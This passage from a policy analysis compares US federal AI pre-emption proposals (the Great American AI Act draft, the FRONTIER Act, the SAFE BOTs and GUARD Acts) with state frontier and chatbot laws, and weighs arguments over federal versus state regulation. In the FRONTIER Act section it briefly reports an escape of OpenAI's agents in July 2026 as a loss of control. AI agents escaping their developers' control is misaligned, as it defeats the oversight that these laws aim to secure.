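A developer that asked a court in December 2026 to stop the Illinois Act from taking effect on January 1 would face the same objection, since Governor Pritzker signed the Act in July. The developer could still challenge it later, but would probably have to comply during the case.

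## What would the bills in Congress put in place of state law?

Judges have little reason under existing law to strike down the frontier laws, so opponents need an act of Congress to remove them. In 2025, Republicans tried to stop states from regulating AI without replacing state rules with federal ones. The main bills of 2026 are narrower. They would override most of SB 53 and the Illinois Act, put similar or stricter federal duties on the largest developers, and leave Adam's Law mostly intact. Congress has not passed any of them, and Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027.

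### The moratorium that failed in 2025

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) explains that the moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing most rules on AI models and automated decisions, but would have let them enforce laws that made AI easier to develop or use. It was broad enough to cover a frontier law, a chatbot law or a ban on biased hiring software.

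The Senate can pass this kind of budget bill by a simple majority, but only if its provisions are mainly about federal spending or revenue. Senators therefore turned the moratorium into a condition on new broadband money. A state could take the money and suspend its AI laws, or refuse it and keep enforcing them. Trump's December 2025 order later used broadband money in much the same way.

Negotiators cut the moratorium from ten years to five, but their deal collapsed, and in July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Opposition to pre-emption was less widespread than that vote suggests. Ted Cruz of Texas, who had led the push for the moratorium in the Senate, voted to remove it after the deal collapsed.

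Congress passes a defence bill every year, so legislators often try to attach measures to it that could not pass alone. AI Tool Briefing's *Great American AI Act* recounts that the attempt to add AI pre-emption to the bill for the 2026 fiscal year failed too.

### What the White House has offered

The legislative framework that the White House sent to Congress in March 2026 was four pages of policy direction with no enforcement mechanism, according to AI Tool Briefing. It left the difficult drafting to legislators.

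In early June, Trump signed an executive order on the security of frontier models. It sets up a voluntary system in which some developers share a model with federal agencies before its public release, so that the agencies can assess risks to national security and cybersecurity. The order doesn't replace any state duty, so developers that take part must still follow California's and Illinois's laws.

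### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, two days after Roll Call reported on that order, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act to collect comments before formally introducing a bill. Two other Republicans and two other Democrats joined them. Much of the 269-page draft deals with research, cybersecurity and jobs. For example, it would require employers to disclose when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff.

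The part of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) on frontier models borrows heavily from state laws. It uses the same thresholds to define a frontier model and a large frontier developer. Large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework covering nearly the same topics as Illinois's law requires.

Some of the differences favour companies. A developer with annual revenue of $50 million or less would have no duties under the draft's frontier rules, whatever models it trained. Illinois requires such a developer to publish a report on each frontier model and to report serious incidents. The draft would also ban false statements only in reports on individual models, and only if the developer makes them knowingly.

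In other respects, the draft is stricter than the state laws. The states count only deaths or damage from a single incident towards a catastrophic risk, but the draft has no such limit, so thousands of small thefts by one model might together reach $1 billion. The draft would also close a gap in the Illinois Act by requiring developers to report the theft of model weights even if nobody had yet used them to cause harm.

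### Who would enforce the federal rules?

The draft would give a legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a body within the Commerce Department. Most of its work would be advisory. It would evaluate American and foreign AI systems, write voluntary standards and help companies secure their models. It would need a company's consent to publish information the company shared for that work, and no government could use that information to regulate the company.

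The centre would also license auditors, receive reports of safety incidents and refer possible violations to the attorney general. The draft authorises $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, and the centre could also charge fees to auditors and large developers.

The Secretary of Commerce could write binding rules on how developers assess and reduce catastrophic risk. This would be a large change from the state laws, which mostly leave developers to write their own safety rules.

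Federal audits would also cover more than Illinois's. A large developer would have to hire a licensed auditor within a year of the law's passage and have an audit every six months. The auditor would check whether the company had followed its framework, as in Illinois, and whether its safety measures were adequate.

But the draft's standard for "adequate" is odd. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. Suppose an auditor believes a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, which is an expected loss of $10 billion. If the model's expected benefits were $20 billion, it could pass on a simple reading of the test, despite the 1% chance of disaster. An auditor could weigh large losses more heavily, but the definition doesn't require it.

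The centre could revoke an auditor's licence if models the auditor had approved turned out not to be safe enough. This would give auditors a reason to be strict, which Illinois's auditors mostly lack. But the public would see less than in Illinois, because auditors would send their reports to the centre, which would publish only periodic summaries of the combined findings. State attorneys general could ask for the full reports.

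The federal attorney general and state attorneys general who opted in could also sue developers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a company that published its framework 90 days late could owe up to $90 million. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that the draft may be more lenient than the state laws, which don't clearly limit fines for a continuing violation to $1 million a day. That could be true if a court counts many violations in one day, but the draft looks much harsher on a company that neglects a single duty for months.

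The draft omits some of the states' rules. Large developers would not have to register or run an anonymous internal channel for whistleblowers. But it would protect employees and contractors of AI companies who report any violation of federal AI law, and a worker who suffered retaliation could get reinstatement and double back pay, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

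### Which state laws would the draft suspend?

For three years, the draft would bar states from adopting, keeping or enforcing any law that specifically regulates the development of an AI model. It would still allow laws that apply to everyone, lawsuits based on judge-made law, and laws on how people use AI or how companies distribute and offer it.

Many state laws regulate both development and release, so that line is less clear than it sounds. Trahan's office published a list to help. According to Roll Call, the office listed the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as laws that would be "federalized". The draft uses that word without giving it a different effect from pre-emption. The office also listed AB 2013, California's law on disclosing training data, and part of another California law, on watermarks for AI content. A court might consult the list, but it would start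 with the text of the draft.

The draft would void most of the Illinois Act. The Act's framework and yearly audit apply only to companies that train frontier models, and concern how those companies assess and secure the models. Illinois would have a better argument for keeping some other duties. A developer must produce a transparency report only when it releases a model, and the draft spares laws on distribution. The summaries of risk from internal use concern what a company does with a model it may have finished training. Illinois might defend both as rules on release and use, but the draft has its own versions of these duties, so a judge would probably conclude that Congress meant to replace them.

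The draft would therefore replace Illinois's 72-hour deadline for incident reports with a 15-day one. The public would also lose the redacted audit reports it could otherwise read from about 2028. The state's general whistleblower protection should survive because it covers workers in every industry.

By the same reasoning, California would lose nearly all of its law, SB 53. It would lose less than Illinois, since SB 53 already has a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents and doesn't require audits. California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack could probably continue, because Attorney General Bonta relied on unfair competition and public nuisance laws that apply to every business.

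**Adam's Law** would largely survive pre-emption. The draft defines an AI model as a set of numerical weights, so "developing" a model means producing those weights. A two-hour daily limit, parental controls and a ban on selling a child's data do not change the weights. They regulate the product that a company offers to the public.

The clauses on what a chatbot may say are the most exposed to pre-emption. Future of Privacy Forum warns that a chatbot law is harder to defend if it requires companies to change how they train, test or design a model before release. A company might argue that it can't stop its chatbot from simulating romance without retraining the model. But in the SAFE-Teen tests, a short instruction greatly reduced romantic talk without any retraining. A start-up that rents a model can also comply by adding instructions and filters. California could use both facts to show that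 its law doesn't specifically regulate development.

### What happens when the three years end?

If the president had signed the draft on March 1, 2027, the state laws would presumably have lost their force that day, since the sponsors' summary mentions no delay for pre-emption. Developers would have had to report on new models immediately. They would also have had to report incidents after the federal centre set up a system, which could have taken until late August. But they would have had until March 1, 2028 to publish a framework and hire an auditor.

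For up to a year, then, no American law would have required large developers to have a safety framework, which California has required since January 2026. A company could have removed its framework from its website during that time, though fear of bad publicity would probably have deterred most.

The pre-emption would have ended on March 1, 2030. The federal rules on frameworks, model reports and incidents would have ended then too, unless Congress renewed them. The law creating the federal centre would also have expired, leaving nobody to license the auditors. The states would have given up their frontier rules for three years in exchange for about two years of federal frameworks and audits.

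Unless Congress acted, the state laws would probably have become enforceable again in 2030, because pre-emption suspends a state law without repealing it. That deadline could pressure both parties to agree on something better, but Congress often misses deadlines.

### The FRONTIER Act

In July, Obernolte and Trahan turned the frontier part of their draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with the same four co-sponsors. They narrowed the pre-emption after hearing criticism that it was too broad, according to Whitford's *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, had run advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose pre-emption. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), the group called the new bill an improvement that still needed "critical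 changes".

The bill would override state laws that impose new duties on developers to disclose risks, undergo audits or report incidents, but would preserve state authority over consumer protection and minors, according to BillTrack50. Disclosure, audits and incident reporting make up most of SB 53 and the Illinois Act. Adam's Law would be safer from pre-emption than under the June draft, because California would not have to prove that the law concerns the use of AI rather than its development.

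Under the bill text that Trahan's office published, a developer would count as large if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion developing AI. A new laboratory with $150 million in revenue and $1.5 billion in spending over that time would be large under the bill, but too small for the heavier duties in Illinois. A conglomerate with $20 billion in annual revenue that had spent only $800 million on AI would be large in Illinois but not under the bill. The federal test is better because a company's spending on AI is a better guide to what it could build than its sales of other products.

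Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would count as "very large" and have extra duties.

| | Illinois Act | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance audit | Yearly | Every six months | Yearly |
| Outside judgment of whether safety measures are adequate | None | Every six months, for large developers | At least every six months, for very large developers |
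| Licensed auditors | No | Yes | Only for the judgment of adequacy |
| Published audit report | Redacted | Combined summaries only | Redacted |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Theft of model weights before any harm | No report required | Report required | Report required |
| Maximum fine | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |

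Obernolte and Trahan copied much of the compliance audit from Illinois, including the rules on auditors' experience and the restrictions on taking notes. They also adopted Illinois's registration system but raised the fine for failing to register from $1,000 a day to $10,000.

The FRONTIER Act goes further than Illinois's law in three ways. First, a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. SB 53 largely lets companies decide what their frameworks contain, but under the FRONTIER Act a company whose framework fell below the federal minimum would be breaking the law.

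Second, a developer would have to report any loss of control over a model, even if nobody died or was injured. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 would fit this definition much more easily than SB 53's.

Third, the Secretary of Commerce could order a company to stop developing, releasing or using a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would take effect as soon as the company received it. A licensed assessor who found such a risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. Legislators in California and New York tried to ban companies from releasing unreasonably dangerous models, but neither ban became law. The bill would give a similar power to a federal official whom the president can dismiss, so its use would depend heavily on who was president.

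The assessors would have broad immunity. If a model they had approved caused a catastrophe, victims could sue them only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, perhaps few firms would take the work. But an assessor that carelessly missed a danger would not have to pay damages, though it would risk its licence and reputation.

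### Bills on chatbots and children

The frontier bills would mostly leave chatbot rules to the states, but other federal bills would not. The Future of Privacy Forum counted five major proposals on chatbots by June 2026. Two of them would treat Adam's Law in very different ways.

Representatives Erin Houchin, a Republican, and Jake Auchincloss, a Democrat, introduced the SAFE BOTs Act in December 2025. The bill resembles California's first chatbot law. Chatbots would have to tell minors that they are AI, give them information about crisis lines when they mention suicide, and suggest a break after three hours. As introduced, the bill would also override state laws that cover the same matters. Adam's Law requires a detailed crisis protocol and notices that a chatbot is AI, so the bill could override those sections. A court might well decide that the bill also overrides the one-hour limit on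 sessions, because the three-hour break covers the same matter.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the much stricter GUARD Act in October 2025. It would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbot companies to verify every user's age. State laws would remain in force if they protected users at least as well. California could keep most of Adam's Law, but its rules on how a companion should treat a child would matter less if no child could lawfully use one.

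A bill with modest protections could weaken California's rules for children more than a strict one, depending on a single clause about state law.

| Proposal | Federal duty | Treatment of state law | Enforcement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium | None | Suspends most state AI laws for ten years, later five | In the Senate version, a condition on broadband money | The Senate removed it in July 2025 |
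| White House framework | None by itself | Asks Congress to pre-empt | None | Sent to Congress in March 2026 |
| June 2026 order | Voluntary review of new models | No effect | None | Signed |
| FRONTIER Act | Frameworks, audits and incident reports | Overrides similar duties on developers; keeps rules on consumers and minors | Federal and state attorneys general; emergency orders | In House committees since July 2026 |
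| SAFE BOTs Act | Notices, crisis information and break advice for minors | Overrides state laws on the same matters | Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general | Introduced in December 2025 |
| GUARD Act | Age checks; no AI companions for minors | Keeps laws that protect users at least as well | Attorney general; fines of up to $100,000 | Introduced in October 2025 |

### What Dario Amodei proposed in November

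Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a more demanding law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the laboratories. The government could block a risky training run. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause in AI development.

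The FRONTIER Act already contains parts of this, including outside assessment and the power to stop development of a dangerous model. The waiting period is new, and none of the three state frontier laws has anything like it. It would apply when a company starts using a model internally, which may be months before the public sees it.

Amodei's outline is not a bill. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, Trump's adviser, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry writes rules to suit itself.

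### What the elections changed

The bills had poor prospects even before November. The House Democrats' commission on AI said in June that the Great American AI Act "does not meet the enormity" of the problem, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that a leading House Democrat had undercut the draft. The White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). In late September, Congress was unlikely to do much about AI before the midterms, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

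The FRONTIER Act expires with the current Congress in early January unless both houses pass it first. Its sponsors could reintroduce it, but Democratic committee chairs would then decide whether it got a hearing.

Democrats have said much more about the rules they want than about what should happen to state laws. Chuck Schumer, who is expected to lead the Senate, named the cost of electricity for data centres as a priority, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Trahan plans bills that would require independent experts to test leading models against safety standards and would clarify that companies can be liable when AI systems cause harm. Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected senator from Michigan, campaigned for an independent agency to police AI companies. None of these plans requires Congress to override state laws.

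Trump can veto any bill Congress passes, and he has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. An override would therefore need many Republican votes.

A bargain is possible, since Trump wants pre-emption and Democrats want rules for developers. The FRONTIER Act already combines the two. But Trump would have to accept government audits and fines, and many Democrats would have to vote to suspend laws that Democratic governors signed in California, New York and Illinois.

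Democrats could instead attach AI rules to a bill that must pass each year, as Republicans tried to do with pre-emption in 2025. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters that legislation was much more likely than people expected, and that a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition. Until then, Democrats can use their committees to question AI executives under oath, which doesn't require the president's signature.

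## Should one federal rule replace the state laws?

The case for a single national rule is strongest for frontier models, which a few companies develop for the whole country. It is weaker for children's chatbots, because a company can change a chatbot's settings from state to state. In both cases, experience suggests that Congress should write the federal rule before it overrides the state ones.

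The four main positions in this debate differ on whether Congress should stop the states from regulating AI and, if so, how much it must do first.

### Pre-empt now, with light federal rules

In November 2025, President Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" to replace fifty state regimes, according to Jung's *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026). His advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks prepared the framework that the White House sent to Congress in March 2026. Digital Health Insights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026) reports that they wanted existing agencies to handle oversight. An opinion article on ArcaMax quotes their request for a "minimally burdensome national standard", "not 50 discordant ones".

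The American Innovators Network, which fought the Illinois audit clause, argues in *A Federal Pause on State AI Regulation Is the Pro-Innovation Path Forward* that states should police harmful uses of AI in their own markets and leave the national market to Congress. When 260 state legislators and 40 attorneys general opposed the 2025 moratorium, Longe and Barkley (2025), in *AI Regulation’s State-by-State Chaos Shows the Need for Federal Leadership*, accused them of "protecting turf". The advocacy group Alliance for the Future says in *Congress Should Set One AI Standard Before It Is Too Late* that pre-emption need not be permanent and would leave states in charge of consumer and child protection.

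Pre-emption that mainly deregulates has some precedent. In 1978 Congress loosened federal control of airlines and barred states from regulating their "rates, routes, or services". But states kept their laws on damaged luggage, airport zoning and much else, as *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) points out. The proposed 2025 moratorium, by contrast, would have covered nearly every state law aimed at AI.

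*When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) reviews earlier technologies and finds that Congress usually puts a federal rule in place of the state laws it removes. The paper adds that the Supreme Court doesn't let Congress just forbid states to legislate, because a pre-emption law must regulate private parties. A moratorium that only barred states from regulating AI might therefore fail in court. Congress could probably avoid this by giving companies a federal right to operate free of certain state rules, which is how the Court has read the Airline Deregulation Act.

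### Pre-empt only in exchange for a strong federal standard

OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the Illinois Act, and both want a national law that goes further. In June 2026 Anthropic urged Congress not to block state laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal one, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). OpenAI calls its approach "reverse federalism", in which states pass similar laws and Congress then turns them into a national one. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) and the framework Anthropic (2026) published the same month set out the terms each company would accept.

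| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| When Congress should pre-empt | Once a comprehensive federal framework is in place | Only once federal law matches or exceeds the strongest measures Anthropic proposes |
| Which state laws would go | Those that regulate the same frontier risks | Those on the specific functions that Congress expressly takes over |
| Outside checks | Yearly compliance audits and periodic technical assessments | Regular independent assessments of catastrophic risk |
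| Dangerous models | A federal centre tests models and recommends changes, but cannot block a release | Several options, including fines and bans on further releases |
| Lawsuits | No blanket protection for companies | Obeying federal law gives no immunity under state law |

Anthropic and OpenAI differ most on which state laws a federal law should replace. Suppose Congress required audits and incident reports but did not create a register of large developers. Illinois could probably keep its own register under Anthropic's proposal, because the federal law would not include one. Under OpenAI's proposal, the state would probably lose its register because it deals with the same frontier risks as the federal law.

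OpenAI's position has changed. In April 2026 it supported a different Illinois bill that would have limited developers' liability for catastrophes. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, told Fortune (2026) that the bill offered "near total protection from liability" in exchange for a very weak requirement. By September the company was endorsing bills it had previously declined to support. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, attributed the change to a recent jump in AI capabilities in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* gives a less flattering explanation, though both may be true: with Congress deadlocked, OpenAI is lobbying for state safety laws that the industry can accept.

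Some state politicians would also accept this trade. According to the law firm Akerman, Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois Act in the state House, said that "the states shouldn't be doing this" and that a federal approach would be best, but that Congress had not taken up the issue. The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* quotes the same remark as an argument against his law. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, a Republican, called pre-emption without a sensible federal framework "just an amnesty for Big Tech" (Washington Examiner's *DeSantis lambastes White House over possibility of blocking state-level AI laws* (2026)).

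People who would accept a federal standard in exchange for pre-emption can still disagree about the terms. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", and thought the June draft of the Great American AI Act failed that test. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has proposed federal transparency rules slightly stronger than the states'. In exchange, states would lose the power to regulate four other subjects for three years: algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure mandates and "mental health". Bullock praises Ball for naming specific subjects but thinks "mental health" is much too broad. It could well cover parts of Adam's Law.

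### Set a federal floor and let states go further

Representative Trahan, who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, now favours "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that are more protective than the bill and override weaker ones. She called for it in a summary dated November 19, 2026, Broadband Breakfast reported. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal chose a similar rule for their bill on AI companions. Hung (2026) proposes federal baselines with conditional pre-emption and waivers for states.

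If federal law set a floor that states could exceed, companies would not get the single set of rules that many of them want, but they would know the minimum that applies in every state.

It can be hard to decide which of two laws is more protective. Suppose a federal law gave developers 15 days to report any loss of control over a model, while a state law gave them 72 hours but required a report only if somebody had died. The state law would have a stricter deadline but cover fewer incidents. Congress would have to say whether a court, an agency or the state decides which law is more protective, and whether to compare the laws clause by clause or as a whole.

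### Leave the matter to the states

In June 2025, Republican governors of seventeen states, including Sarah Sanders of Arkansas and Spencer Cox of Utah, asked congressional leaders to drop the ten-year moratorium (Republican governors, 2025). They supported Trump's goal of American dominance in AI, but objected that their citizens would lose existing protections while waiting for "as-yet-unwritten regulations" from Congress. They wrote, "Let states function as the laboratories of democracy they were intended to be". They were open to federal legislation and hoped that Congress would adopt protections similar to the states'.

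Cox repeated the point in February 2026 and expressed particular concern for children (Nextgov's *Republican governor asserts states' right to legislate AI* (2026)). A few weeks later, 50 Republican state legislators wrote to Trump to complain that officials were pressuring Utah lawmakers, according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026).

In June 2026 a coalition of state legislators asked Congress to reject the draft Great American AI Act. They argued that it would "tie the hands of lawmakers at a moment of rapid technological transformation", according to StateScoop's *Coalition of state lawmakers again urges Congress to reject AI preemption proposal*. They also complained that the draft would override state laws on model development without a federal framework to replace them. That complaint is unfair to the draft's rules on catastrophic risk, which were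 stricter than the states' in several ways, but it is reasonable for other subjects the draft could also have removed from state control, such as training models with copyrighted work.

State Republicans are divided. The Florida House declined to hear DeSantis's proposed AI bill of rights. Its speaker, Danny Perez, said he would rather let federal regulators lead, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026). If AI were left to the states, some would therefore have few rules, except where companies apply another state's rules nationwide.

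### Do large states make law for the whole country?

Opponents of the state laws complain that California sets the rules for the rest of the country. An article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, argues that California's bill SB 1047 would have let the state "extraterritorially dictate AI development across the nation".

The complaint that a few states are setting rules for the whole country is largely accurate for frontier models, and supporters of the laws agree. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three state laws as a de facto national standard, and OpenAI's "reverse federalism" depends on the laws working that way. This has a real democratic drawback, because voters in Ohio have no say in who writes the rules in Illinois or California.

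Whether Congress should step in depends on what the state rules require. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that it makes sense for Congress to override an outlier state if its rule is badly flawed and likely to become the national standard. For example, Vermont passed a law in 2014 requiring labels on genetically modified food, although most experts thought such food posed no extra risk. About half the states were considering similar measures. In 2016, less than a month after Vermont's law took effect, Congress replaced it with a much weaker federal one.

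California's SB 53 has become a national standard, but it is hardly an outlier, because New York and Illinois have copied it. Illinois's yearly audit is more unusual, but OpenAI has asked Congress to adopt a similar one, so it is difficult to call the audit one state's eccentric preference. The complaint that one state is imposing its preferences on the country would be much stronger if a state revived SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models.

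Congress can let one large state set its own rules without accepting fifty sets of rules, as it did with car emissions. California set the country's first limits on car exhaust in the early 1960s because of smog over Los Angeles. Carmakers opposed the limits, then argued that California was a special case. When New York and Pennsylvania considered their own limits, the industry asked for a national standard. In 1967 Congress overrode state limits but let California seek a waiver to keep stricter ones.

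In 1977 Congress also let other states copy California's rules, and more than a dozen have. Carmakers have had to meet at most two standards, and federal regulators later adopted many limits that California had tried first. But the arrangement depends on politics in Washington. In 2025 Congress and Trump cancelled three of California's waivers, including one for its plan to end sales of new petrol-only cars by 2035, and California sued.

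The Clean Air Act also offers one answer to the problem with Trahan's floor. Under the Act, California decides whether its standards, taken together, protect the public at least as well as the federal ones. The Environmental Protection Agency can refuse a waiver only on a few grounds, such as a finding that California's judgment was arbitrary.

Like carmakers, AI laboratories spend heavily before they sell anything and want one design for the whole country. But a carmaker can build a separate version for California, whereas a laboratory that publishes a safety framework for California has published it for everyone. A waiver for frontier rules would in practice let California set the national standard. It would also be harder to tell whether a state's rule was stricter, because regulators can measure exhaust emissions but there is no agreed way to measure a model's catastrophic risk.

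The comparison works better for chatbots, whose settings a company can vary by state much as a carmaker can ship different cars.

### Do states know enough to judge frontier models?

Lehane argued in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) that states should not manage significant national security risks or conduct highly technical reviews, because federal experts have more resources and access to classified systems. For example, testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon may require information that state employees aren't allowed to see.

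Congress has centralised expertise before, in agencies whose staffing most states could not match. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that the Food and Drug Administration employs thousands of scientists, and that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant.

But the current state laws require very little of state officials. Developers test their own models, and in Illinois private auditors will check whether they kept their promises. A state lawyer can tell that a company failed to publish its framework without any scientific training. The argument about expertise is stronger against proposals to strengthen the state laws. For instance, *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, recommends that other states set substantive standards for an adequate framework, and writing those standards would take expertise.

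Federal expertise is also incomplete. OpenAI's blueprint would make federal testing of the most capable models mandatory only after the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had built up its staff and equipment. If the centre then missed a deadline, the developer could release its model without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that OpenAI specifies pre-emption in much more detail than the measurements, thresholds and assessors the system would need. If Congress followed the blueprint too quickly, it could remove the state rules years before the centre was ready. Congress could avoid this by delaying pre-emption until the centre had started work.

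On children's chatbots, the states have more relevant experience. They run schools, license therapists and investigate child abuse, and their attorneys general have long enforced consumer law.

### Can states experiment with catastrophic risk?

Bullock argues that Congress can't sensibly divide authority over a technology before anyone knows what problems it will cause. Electricity reached American homes in the 1880s, and cities did most of the regulating at first. States began to take over in 1907, and Congress gave a federal agency control of interstate wholesale sales only in 1935, after courts had struck down state attempts to regulate them. If states cannot regulate AI, he says, nobody will find out which of their rules help and which are just a burden.

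Another Lawfare article counters that such experiments can do lasting damage. Early rules may entrench the companies best able to comply, keeping out newcomers and their innovations. This concern is serious for chatbot laws but weaker for the frontier laws, which exempt developers with less than $500 million in revenue from most duties.

Catastrophic risk poses a different problem for state experiments, because nobody can wait for enough catastrophes to compare results. Suppose the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% without a law and 0.5% with a good one. The chance of avoiding one for ten years is then about 90% without the law and 95% with it. After ten years without a catastrophe, legislators would still know almost nothing about whether the law had worked. They couldn't compare states either, because a large developer that follows the strictest rules follows them everywhere.

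Even without a disaster, legislators can still learn from the states whether a rule is well drafted and workable. The attack on Hugging Face showed that SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident could miss a serious loss of control, and the FRONTIER Act has a broader definition. Illinois will find out whether enough competent auditors exist.

The spread of data breach laws shows what state experiments can achieve when the harm is common. In July 2003, California began requiring companies to tell residents when someone might have stolen their personal data. In late 2004, ChoicePoint, a data broker, discovered that fraudsters had obtained records on about 145,000 people. It notified about 35,000 Californians in February 2005, and the rest only after other states protested. Many states then passed their own laws, and by 2018 all fifty had one. Congress debated a general national law many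 times but never passed one.

Because the states acted in different years, researchers could compare them. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti estimated in 2011 that the laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by about 6%. But a company that loses data today still has to check dozens of different definitions and deadlines.

Like the breach law, SB 53 mainly requires companies to disclose things, and other states have copied it. But breach-notice laws took fifteen years to reach every state, and AI may change too fast to wait that long. Catastrophes are also too rare to study statistically, unlike breaches. Chatbot laws are much better suited to this kind of study because many teenagers use chatbots, and the states' rules differ and start on different dates. Researchers could compare outcomes such as crisis calls or time spent online.

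### Do state rules help China?

Alliance for the Future warns that without pre-emption the United States could fall behind its adversaries in military capabilities. In its framework, the White House asks Congress to override state laws that work against a national strategy of "global AI dominance". Lehane argues more narrowly that differing state rules could slow the delivery of cyber-defence tools to the government, allies and companies that run critical infrastructure.

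The Republican governors accepted that AI is the next front in competition with China but wrote that America should not "sacrifice the health, safety, and prosperity of its people in this fight".

The current frontier laws are unlikely to slow American laboratories much. None of the three states requires a company to get official permission before training or releasing a model, and the cost of compliance is small compared with a large laboratory's revenue. A Chinese company that met the thresholds and offered its model in Illinois would have the same legal duties, though the state might struggle to enforce them.

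A strong federal law could slow American companies more than any of these state laws. OpenAI wants federal tests before release, and Anthropic's options include a ban on new releases until a developer corrects its violations. Fu and Phillips-Robins caution that a single regulator can become a bottleneck, and note that critics blame the nuclear and drug regulators for slowing innovation well beyond what safety requires. So the China argument supports light rules, whichever government writes them. It supports pre-emption only if many states are about to pass demanding rules that conflict, which has not happened for frontier models.

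### Would Congress keep a national law up to date?

House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If Congress struggles to pass a first AI law, it might also struggle to revise that law when the technology changes.

Congress can act quickly when an industry wants relief from state laws, as it did over Vermont's food labels. State laws can also lead to strict federal rules. In the late 1980s many states considered bills on nutrition labels, and food manufacturers asked Congress for a single standard. Congress set a strict one and let states enforce it, and the manufacturers accepted it because they feared something worse from the states.

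Pre-emption without a federal standard would remove that fear. Supporters of the 2025 moratorium mostly said that Congress would write national rules later. Bullock replies that the national rules should come first, because Congress will have less reason to bargain over them once companies are free of state laws.

The 2003 federal law on spam shows how a weak national rule can last. That September, California passed a law against sending its residents advertising emails they had not agreed to receive. Residents could have sued for $1,000 per message. The law was due to start on January 1, 2004, but in December Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act, which took effect on that date and overrode state laws on commercial email, except for rules against false or deceptive messages. The federal act allowed companies to send unsolicited advertising until the recipient asked them to stop, and it gave ordinary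 recipients no right to sue.

Spam kept growing for years. California's law might not have done much better, since many spammers hid their identities or worked abroad, but pre-emption meant nobody could find out. Congress has left the Act largely unchanged for more than twenty years.

The same could happen with chatbots if a modest federal law such as the SAFE BOTs Act displaced parts of Adam's Law before anyone knew whether they worked. The main AI companies are large and easy to find, unlike most spammers, so a strict state law on chatbots would have a better chance of working than one on spam. More would therefore be lost if Congress overrode it too early.

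An expiry date on pre-emption would reduce the risk that Congress neglects a national law. Ball suggests three years. Bullock thinks that may be too long and suggests two, noting that ChatGPT was less than three years old when he wrote in November 2025. When pre-emption expires, companies that want to keep a single standard have to ask Congress to renew it, which gives legislators a chance to demand better rules. This works only if the federal duties last at least as long as the pre-emption. Otherwise, companies could be free of both federal and state rules until the pre-emption ran out.
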